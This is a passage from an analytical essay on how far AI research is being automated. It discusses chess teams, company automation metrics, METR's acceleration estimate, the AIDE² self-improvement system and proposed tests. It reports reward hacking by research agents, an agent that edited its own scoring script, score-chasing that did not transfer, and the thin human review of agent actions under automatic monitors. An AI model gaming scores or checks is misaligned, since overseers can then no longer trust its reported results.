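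Qi and Wang cite Bernstein and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong AI outputs could lead radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance affected radiologists differently and could make some perform worse. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate machine will help every doctor, or that having a doctor check the machine's output will make that output safer.

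The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. Brau and colleagues (2024) studied demand planning, in which companies predict how much of each product they will need. A well-designed collaboration between planners and a machine-learning system could substantially outperform both the system alone and the usual practice of letting planners adjust its forecasts. This supports Kasparov's view that process matters, at least while planners still have useful information the system lacks.

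Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that as machines become more reliable, it becomes harder to give people an incentive to stay alert when watching them. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) show with a model that supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are. A supervisor who overrides the machine can't tell whether she helped if nobody checks what would have happened otherwise.

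### How far chess resembles research

Chess supports the handover forecast if research is mostly a series of tasks that machines can learn to do better than people. In chess, people first stopped being useful for calculating moves, then for choosing strategies, and perhaps last for preparing openings. AI research might follow a similar order, with machines taking over coding and experiments before they take over choosing research directions. Even if choosing directions looks secure because it is the last human role left, it could still be temporary.

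Human–machine teams might also stay useful for less time in research than in chess. A chess engine mostly improves at chess, whereas a general AI system can improve at programming, statistics and reading papers at the same time. Anyone who cites chess to defend co-improvement therefore has to explain why human–AI research teams would stay ahead of AI alone for longer than chess teams did.

But chess has a fixed goal, and every game has an undisputed result. AlphaZero could learn from an enormous number of games because a computer could tell immediately who had won. Researchers have to choose their own goals, and the evaluator problem is especially hard to solve in research. On this view, people could keep contributing to research long after they stopped contributing to chess.

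One commenter on avturchin's post objected to Gwern that games with full information and a limited set of moves are a poor guide to everything people do. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have used chess to promote human–machine teams. He has a point, because anyone who dismisses the later chess results as irrelevant to research should also stop relying on the 2005 tournament.

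Because research is hard to check, it is also harder to know whether people are helping. A chess player can compare a rejected engine move with the move she played and look at hundreds of results. A research director who rejects an AI system's proposal rarely finds out what it would have achieved. The company may therefore be unable to tell whether her judgement is better than the machine's, and may remove her too soon or let her hold back the research for years.

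Research also has no limit like the draw in chess, which even a perfect player may be unable to improve on. Even a small human contribution could therefore remain valuable, for instance by directing a very productive laboratory towards a better problem. But without such a limit, AI could also keep improving until people no longer understood the choices well enough to make that contribution.

The easiest way to reconcile the two readings is to divide research by how soon someone can check the result. Chess is a reasonable guide to making code run faster, which can be checked quickly, and people will probably stop improving the machine's work there fairly soon after it overtakes them. Chess is a much poorer guide to choosing a research programme, which takes far longer to check. The chess players who remained useful longest did so by preparing openings, the slowest and most open-ended part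 of their work, but even an opening could be judged by whether it led to wins.

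## How much of AI research people still do

AI companies do their research in private, so outsiders learn how much of it people still do mainly from what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and says the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that public benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover either the speed of research or people's share of it, but not both.

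### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

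Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL5, an AI system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person's help.

These figures imply that people closely directed Claude in roughly two-thirds of the work. Even in the quarter that Claude led, a person wrote the prompt and supervised. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes that quarter as driven by Claude, but under the definition of AL4, a person may still have chosen the task.

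Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method in Chinese.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Work records may also miss some of what people do, since a researcher can drop a bad idea without recording the decision. And the index counts tasks that have crossed a threshold, so it can jump even when ability rises smoothly. If Claude had needed close direction on many tasks only because it failed slightly too often, a modest improvement could have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4 at once. The rise to 26 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude became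 26 times as useful. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one.

### OpenAI's research intern

Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* described OpenAI's plan to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built its automated research intern, which it defines as a system that performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

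More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents hypothetically succeeded at 70 per cent of such tasks, they completed fewer than 35 per cent without help. It also doesn't distinguish one-line corrections from major interventions. The figure fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, who is supposed to work under direction, but it shows how far the agents are from working alone.

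Anthropic's data on coding sessions show that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

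The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI grouped its tasks by length and Anthropic by how open-ended they were. Anthropic also used a Claude model to determine which of its sessions had succeeded. Part of the rise could come from engineers learning which problems to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the success rate in the short term.

### Whether research has become faster

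Companies have often measured AI's effect on speed by asking their staff. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, and the company thinks the figure is somewhat too high. In informal Slack polls in October, estimates for the latest model went as high as twelvefold.

METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR had raised a similar problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which cites its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

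METR has since looked much more closely. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. The main conclusion of the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

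The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index and unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
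| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. The new estimate also exceeds what some close observers expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Hyperdimensional's essay had described cases where automated research multiplied annual gains in software efficiency by 1.2, two or ten, and called the tenfold case unlikely. METR's estimate is close to the twofold case, though it measures ability instead of efficiency.

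METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI made it about two-thirds faster than that.

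Researchers could work four times as fast on some tasks and gain only two-thirds in overall speed. By Amdahl's law, this happens if the fourfold speedup applies to a little over half of the work. The rest of the work might be human decisions, or it might be experiments limited by how fast the chips can run them.

The twofold figure calls for caution for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. thezvi points out that the scores of publicly available models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in the rate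 of progress. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on models the public can't test.

Readers can't check most of the other evidence either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would have given other developers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement of material that METR found hard to interpret.

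Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and they told METR that progress comes mainly from people working with AI, not from AI working entirely by itself. METR saw signs that AI's independent contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up a great deal while still depending on its researchers.

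That makes it harder to use full automation as the point to start worrying. METR had already objected, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

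### Experiments with a goal that people set

AI does best on problems where someone has already defined a numerical measure of success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

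The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. The human figure also doesn't show how far a researcher could get in a month. But the test is the same each time, so the rise from threefold to 52-fold reflects a real improvement at this kind of work.

A harder test came in April 2026, when Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

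share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, recovering half of the gap would mean reaching 70 per cent.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of computing. On the invented scale, the researchers would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

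The agents had about ten times as many hours as the two people, who would have put in perhaps 80 between them in a week. That may not matter to a company, since agent time cost only about $22 an hour and many agents can work at once. But the result doesn't show that an hour of an agent's research is worth more than an hour of a person's.

A larger problem is that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were trying to raise a score, and some of the methods that raised it may have worked only in the small setting where they could measure it. Anthropic concluded that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. This included choosing a problem on which progress could be measured and creating the scoring rubric, and the agents would have had no goal without them.

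### An agent that improves research agents

Weco AI, which builds research agents, has tried to automate the work of improving them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that spent eight days rewriting a research agent's code without human help. The system changed the agent's harness but not its underlying model. The harness is the code that controls what the model sees, what it tries next and how it checks its work.

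AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent edits a program to score as high as it can on a research task, and stops when it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and scores of earlier versions of the inner agent and proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on every task and averages the scores of its final solutions on data the agent never saw. If the average beats the best so far, the outer loop edits that version next.

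The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and seven set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. A commercial agent that Weco's developers had built over two years scored 0.749. One further run accepted two rewrites, and another accepted four.

The best of 99 noisy grades is probably partly due to luck, so the final grade likely overstates the gain. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on four tests that had not been used to choose the rewrites.

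| Test | Starting agent | Final rewritten agent | Agent built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The rewritten agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, so the loop's changes also work on tasks that weren't used to develop them. The rewritten agent's lead over the human-built agent is less certain. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference is about the size of the measurement error. The weather test was a single task that each agent attempted three times, and the human-built agent's results varied widely. The lead on ALE-Bench is clear, but even the stripped-down starting agent scored slightly higher than the human-built one there, which suggests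 that Weco's product was not especially good at that kind of problem.

Many of the rewrites dealt with practical problems familiar to engineers who build such systems. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made the typical prompt about 50 times smaller on two of the tests and left more of the budget for further attempts. When it got stuck, it also tried a different strategy, starting from its best solution so far. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes produced the gains, and some may do nothing.

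People had fixed almost everything around the loop:

- **The models.** Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash did the research tasks throughout.
- **The tasks.** The developers chose three families: training models, solving combinatorial problems and improving other agents' harnesses.
- **The budget.** Every version had the same amount of money for each task.
- **The scoring.** The developers decided what counted as a good solution, kept the test data hidden and set the rule for accepting a rewrite.

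The human-built agent that proposed the rewrites didn't change during the eight days either, so AIDE² produced better research agents but did not use them to propose later rewrites. A self-sustaining process would need each new agent to be better at improving agents too.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to see whether their system's improvements make further improvements easier. They put the best version from the first 50 steps in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent seemed to get near its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to establish that. More runs would have cost too much, so the team can't say either way.

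The rewritten agents became less prone to reward hacking, although nobody had selected them for that. In a separate set of 38 cases, the rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent, which is only about three more cases. The final agent also fixed a scoring script that marked every test as failed if one crashed. The fix was useful, but an agent that can edit its own scoring script could also change it to get higher scores.

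AIDE² fits what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study this kind of improvement. Typically, an automatic signal guides the system and a person audits its output. They found very few systems that check and apply their own improvements without human review, and even fewer that also rewrite their own definition of "better".

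### Research questions without a ready-made score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

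Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But this experiment covers a part of research that the others leave out. The weak-to-strong agents and AIDE² could see from a score whether they were making progress. Here the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer, and the experts weren't convinced. The evaluator problem would predict this contrast, though experts might also find a study unconvincing for reasons other than the agents' poor judgement.

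### Choosing the next step

Day-to-day research consists largely of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice had sent the session off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

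Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview raised this to 64 per cent in April 2026. Because of how Anthropic picked the moments, it is unsafe to conclude from these figures that Claude now has better research judgement than the company's staff.

Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and the quality of each one's suggestions varies independently over the same range. Overall, the model's suggestion would be better half the time. But when the researcher's suggestion fell in the worse half of her range, the model's would be better three-quarters of the time, because hers would be below average while the model's would be average, on the whole. The model's would be better only a quarter of the time when hers fell in the better half.

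Anthropic checked this with 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move had already been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of them. In the simplified example, an equal partner would score 75 and 25 per cent, so scores of 64 and 20 would make Claude slightly worse than the researchers. But Anthropic didn't divide all moments into a better and a worse half, so the example shows the direction of the effect but can't fairly rank Claude against the researchers.

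How often Claude would win overall depends on how often researchers choose badly. If p is the share of moments at which they do, and every moment resembles one set or the other, then

Claude's overall win rate = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If researchers chose badly a quarter of the time, Claude would make the better suggestion 31 per cent of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if researchers chose badly more than about 68 per cent of the time.

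Claude could still be valuable at a lower win rate if researchers asked for its suggestions only when they were stuck. But they would need to notice at the time that they were stuck, whereas Anthropic identified the detours after it knew how each session had gone.

The judge also had to estimate what the model's suggestion would have led to, because nobody had carried it out, whereas it had the actual results of the researcher's choice. The second set of moments shows that the judge, also a Claude model, didn't automatically favour Claude's suggestions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is the most informative part of the test, because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 of them, chance could shift either figure by about eight points, so Claude has probably improved at these decisions, but by an uncertain amount.

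### What the evidence covers

The studies are much stronger on some steps of research than on others.

| Step of research | Who did it in the studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | AI, usually with a goal and a score from people | Faster than people, and often better, when a program can score the work |
| Choosing the next step | AI in the weak-to-strong project and AIDE², people and AI together in ordinary sessions | Claude often beats a poor human choice and usually loses to a good one |
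| Choosing the problem | People in every study | Nobody compared AI's choices with people's |
| Judging the result | Automatic scores, AI judges or human experts | Experts rejected the agents' work in both cases where they judged it |

Evidence is lacking on how well AI chooses research problems, and a test might show it doing better or worse than people expect. Hyperdimensional's essay argues that models often fail altogether at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but this is one observer's impression from early 2026, before several of the models in these studies came out. A fair test would be slow because researchers would have to work on both the AI's problems and the people's long enough to see which were worthwhile.

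The essay also points out that choosing a problem inside a company takes more than an idea. A researcher may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to give her computing time that another team also wants. An AI system could propose an excellent problem and still need someone with authority to reassign chips from another project.

AI already does much of the judging of results, including in the measurements themselves. Claude models rated the automation index, decided which coding sessions had succeeded and compared the next steps. Anthropic also relies on AI to watch its agents for dangerous behaviour. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts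 a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

Those 50 cases give some idea of how small a part of the agents' activity people can examine directly, though they concern safety and don't measure how much people check whether experiments are sound. One Anthropic employee said that on good days everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter. On other days everything breaks and they realise, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

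## What observations would tell the views apart

An impressive result may be little help in choosing between two forecasts if both made it likely. Suppose someone gives equal odds to the handover forecast and to the view that AI research will keep needing people. She then sees a result that had a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the handover forecast is right and a 90 per cent chance if the other view is right. She should now give the handover forecast about 51 per cent. To learn more, she needs a test on which the two views predict clearly different results.

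### Evidence that fits both views

Both views predict that AI companies will produce far more code, so a rise in code output wouldn't tell them apart. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even if he is right, productivity could double under Amdahl's law while people still did nearly half of the original work. Self-reported speed-ups don't distinguish the views either, because even a real fourfold gain would be possible while people still did almost a quarter of that work.

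Benchmark records are also compatible with both views, because people usually choose the problem and the score. The apparent pace of progress can also depend on the measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments. The best models have become twice as good every 3 months since December 2025, measured by how little computing they need to match an expert. The same tests give a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration, when models are measured by their final scores.

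### Why a falling human share may not reach zero

People's share of the work in AI research is falling, but it could level off above zero. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents in materials science, separates the human work of setting up a system, which happens once, from the work of steering each project. If the set-up takes 40 hours and steering takes 2 hours a project, people spend 42 hours on the first project. The average falls to 6 hours over ten projects and 2.4 over a hundred, but it never drops below the 2 hours of steering that each project needs.

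A few years of data might not show whether some AI research will always need people. Suppose people now do 40 per cent of the work. In one case, their share halves every year. In the other, 2 per cent of the work will always need people, and only the rest of their share halves. After three years the shares are 5 and 6.75 per cent, too close for a rough measure to distinguish. After ten years they are 0.04 and 2.04 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people would then limit the total speed-up to about 2,500 times in the first case and 49 times in the second.

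The work left to people may also differ in kind from the work that gets automated. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR risk assessment of four frontier companies, which found no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents. A company could automate almost all its coding and still have people make those decisions. But even if people's share of the work stayed at 2 per cent for several years, that wouldn't prove they are essential, because the next model might be able to do the rest.

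### Tests of whether research needs people

| Test | Prediction if research will stop needing people | Prediction if it will keep needing them | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched projects with and without human direction | Direction stops improving the results | Directed projects stay better on open-ended questions | Partial comparisons only |
| Computing saved by an hour of human judgement | Falls to zero | Stays the same or rises | Almost none for mixed teams |
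| Human interventions by task length | Disappear even from the longest tasks | Persist on the longest tasks | Some company figures |
| Several AI generations without new human-made tests | Hidden test scores keep rising | Hidden scores level off | None for frontier models |

For every test, the result one view predicts would count against the other. A result from today's models would count less against the handover forecast, because that forecast allows people to be useful for now. Researchers therefore need to repeat the tests as models improve.

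The most direct test is to remove human direction and see what difference it makes. Researchers would give two copies of an AI system the same open question and computing budget, with a person directing only one. Outside experts would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. They rate the feasibility of these trials as moderate because skilled participants are expensive and the rules for working together have to be fixed in advance.

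Jaffe and Sherburn have run part of this comparison. In each of eight tasks, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments, and the same AI coder carried them out on one chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is good evidence that AI can now match experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem with a clear score. But the experts weren't allowed to use AI for the design, so the study can't show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone.

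People had also chosen all the problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by more than half. The evaluator problem would predict this drop, but with only four tasks it could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so a lack of new ideas doesn't distinguish AI from people on tasks like these.

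The nearest existing test on open-ended questions is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The reviewers had written the original papers and knew that they were judging AI's work. Blind judging is possible, as in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), for which a team submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop. The reviewers there knew that some submissions came from AI but not which, and the workshop accepted one of the three.

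But blind reviews are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a convincing trial would need many projects. If reviewers preferred the human-directed version in 65 per cent of pairs, researchers would need about 85 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of telling that preference from a coin toss. At $3,000 a project, the model use for those 170 projects would cost about $510,000. Chips and experts' pay would add to that, but a large AI company could easily afford the total.

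A comparison of autonomous and human-guided papers should use human judges and papers on the same topic. *Agon* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI reviewers scored the same manuscripts substantially higher than human experts did. In *PaperClaw* (2026), an AI judge gave an autonomous paper and a human-guided one the same overall score, but the papers were about different subjects, so the tie is very weak evidence that guidance made no difference.

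Researchers could also use matched projects to estimate the monetary value of human judgement. Suppose an AI system needs $8,000 of computing to get a result alone, but only $3,000 when a person directs it for five hours. Each hour of direction then saves $1,000 of computing. That saving should fall to zero, even for open-ended research, if people stop being useful, but it may rise if their judgement stays essential, because each decision will direct more computing.

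Measuring only the quality of the final result would miss much of this. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) compares checkpoints in archived and simulated work by AI agents. Final quality was identical in 2,320 of 2,537 comparisons, but the number of tokens the agent still needed to finish often differed by more than 20 per cent, in either direction.

METR (2026) compared the cost of people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500 of labour. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent, and above which they would achieve more. It estimated horizons from $0 to $3,000. If agents eventually did better than people at every budget, that would be strong evidence that they could do this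 kind of optimisation alone. It wouldn't show that people add nothing when they work with agents, because METR hasn't measured how the two perform together.

OpenAI already reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), which used agents to design ways for networked computers to reach agreement, found that people were needed before, during and after a run, so a useful log would also record when they stepped in. But some interventions can matter much more than others. In an experiment described in *Pando* (2026), an agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. None pointed it to any of its nine breakthroughs, but a suggestion to try radical approaches got it out of a plateau. Researchers could test whether it would have escaped anyway by restarting it from a saved copy and leaving out the suggestion.

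To test whether AI can do without human evaluators, a company could freeze its human-made tests and let AI systems develop several generations of models, writing any new tests themselves. Outsiders would measure each model on hidden problems and keep the scores from being used in development. If those scores kept rising for five generations, it would be hard to argue that the research needed people to judge its progress. If only the internal scores rose, the evaluator problem would be the likely explanation. Weco's ignition test was a small step towards such an experiment, but its result was inconclusive.

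### Separating AI feedback from spending

AI progress can speed up without any help from AI. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies three yearly gains: about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency. Together they increase effective computing about 11 times a year. If investment grew fivefold instead, effective computing would increase about 22 times a year, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

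More efficient algorithms don't prove feedback, because companies have also hired more researchers and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the growth in total research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose people account for 40 per cent of spending, experiments for 50 and AI agents for 10, and that in one year these inputs grow twofold, threefold and tenfold. Effort grows about 2.9 times, and the agents account for about a fifth of that growth. They would account for about half if their share of spending were 30 per cent, with people at 30 and experiments at 40, but no company has published the agents' actual share.

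Even the agents' part of the growth may not all be feedback, since a company could have paid to run more copies of the same model. The strength of the feedback depends on how much more research people and agents get done when the model improves. In a note for METR, two of the economists call this the most uncertain link in their model. A company could measure it by randomly giving some teams a newer model and others an older one, with the same staff and computing. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at roughly 15 per cent per index point, so a model 4 points better would have to make research about 75 per cent more productive.

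They also list data that companies could release:

| Data | What it would help to measure | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train models since 2024 | Growth in efficiency | Uncertain estimates |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human effort | Estimates of total headcount |
| Computing spent on experiments, by field and year | Whether chips limit research | An estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 |
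| Computing spent on running AI for research | Growth in AI labour | No figures for its share of spending |
| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Growth in all research effort | Estimates for some companies, but no series over time |
| Results from AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How much AI contributes | Mostly benchmark results |

To find out whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, companies could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. That would be expensive, so they could instead ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, chips would probably limit what extra AI researchers could achieve.

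A period when spending and computing stopped growing would be especially informative. If acceleration is self-sustaining, progress should keep speeding up. If progress slowed instead, growth in spending and computing had probably been driving the acceleration. But a slowdown could also occur because some algorithms help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale.

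### Four properties of the feedback loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks the feedback into properties that companies could measure. Gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. Closure, χ, is the fraction of that potential which survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next model. Hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. They combine in a "reproduction number", much like the one for an epidemic:

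R = χ × a / σ

A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle of development if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. With a gain of 3, closure of 0.5 and hardening of 2, R is 0.75. If the company then raised closure to 0.8 by using more of what its AI systems produced, R would rise to 1.2 even though its models were no more capable.

The fourth property is delay, the time an improvement takes to speed up further research. In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply a small improvement by at most R. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the improvement would take nearly two years to double, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin almost unnoticed. Progress can also be fast while R stays below 1. In one of his illustrative scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He concludes that rapid growth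 is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress is amplifying itself.

Trials with older and newer models could measure gain, and records of which AI-written changes reached the next model could help estimate closure. Companies already know roughly how long a development cycle takes. To estimate hardening, they could give the same agent the same budget to improve each successive model and see how quickly the improvements shrank. None of these measurements is public for a whole frontier company, and Burtsev chose his values to illustrate different outcomes.

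Studying one company might not be enough, since companies learn from one another. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, plus 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together their number is 1.1. A value above 1 wouldn't prove that research no longer needed people, because closure can be high while people do part of the work efficiently.

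### Tests of augmentation

The forecast that AI will outpace human augmentation would be less credible if a treatment gave healthy adults a large, lasting gain in reasoning before AI could do the hardest research alone. To test a treatment, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to receive it or a placebo, test them on unfamiliar problems, and test them again a year after treatment ended. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 5 IQ points, they would need about 140 people in each group, but for a gain of 15 points they would need only 16. A small trial would therefore be enough to detect strong intelligence amplification, though no treatment has yet passed such a test.

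To show that augmentation could help people keep up with AI, an implant would have to do more than match a mouse. If people could use one to steadily communicate 50 bits per second of their own choices, not counting anything the decoder predicted for them, that would be strong evidence against the estimate that thought itself is limited to about 10 bits per second. Researchers would then need to test whether implant users solved more problems than people with a keyboard and the same AI system. If the implant users only finished typing sooner, the implant would have done little to help them keep up.

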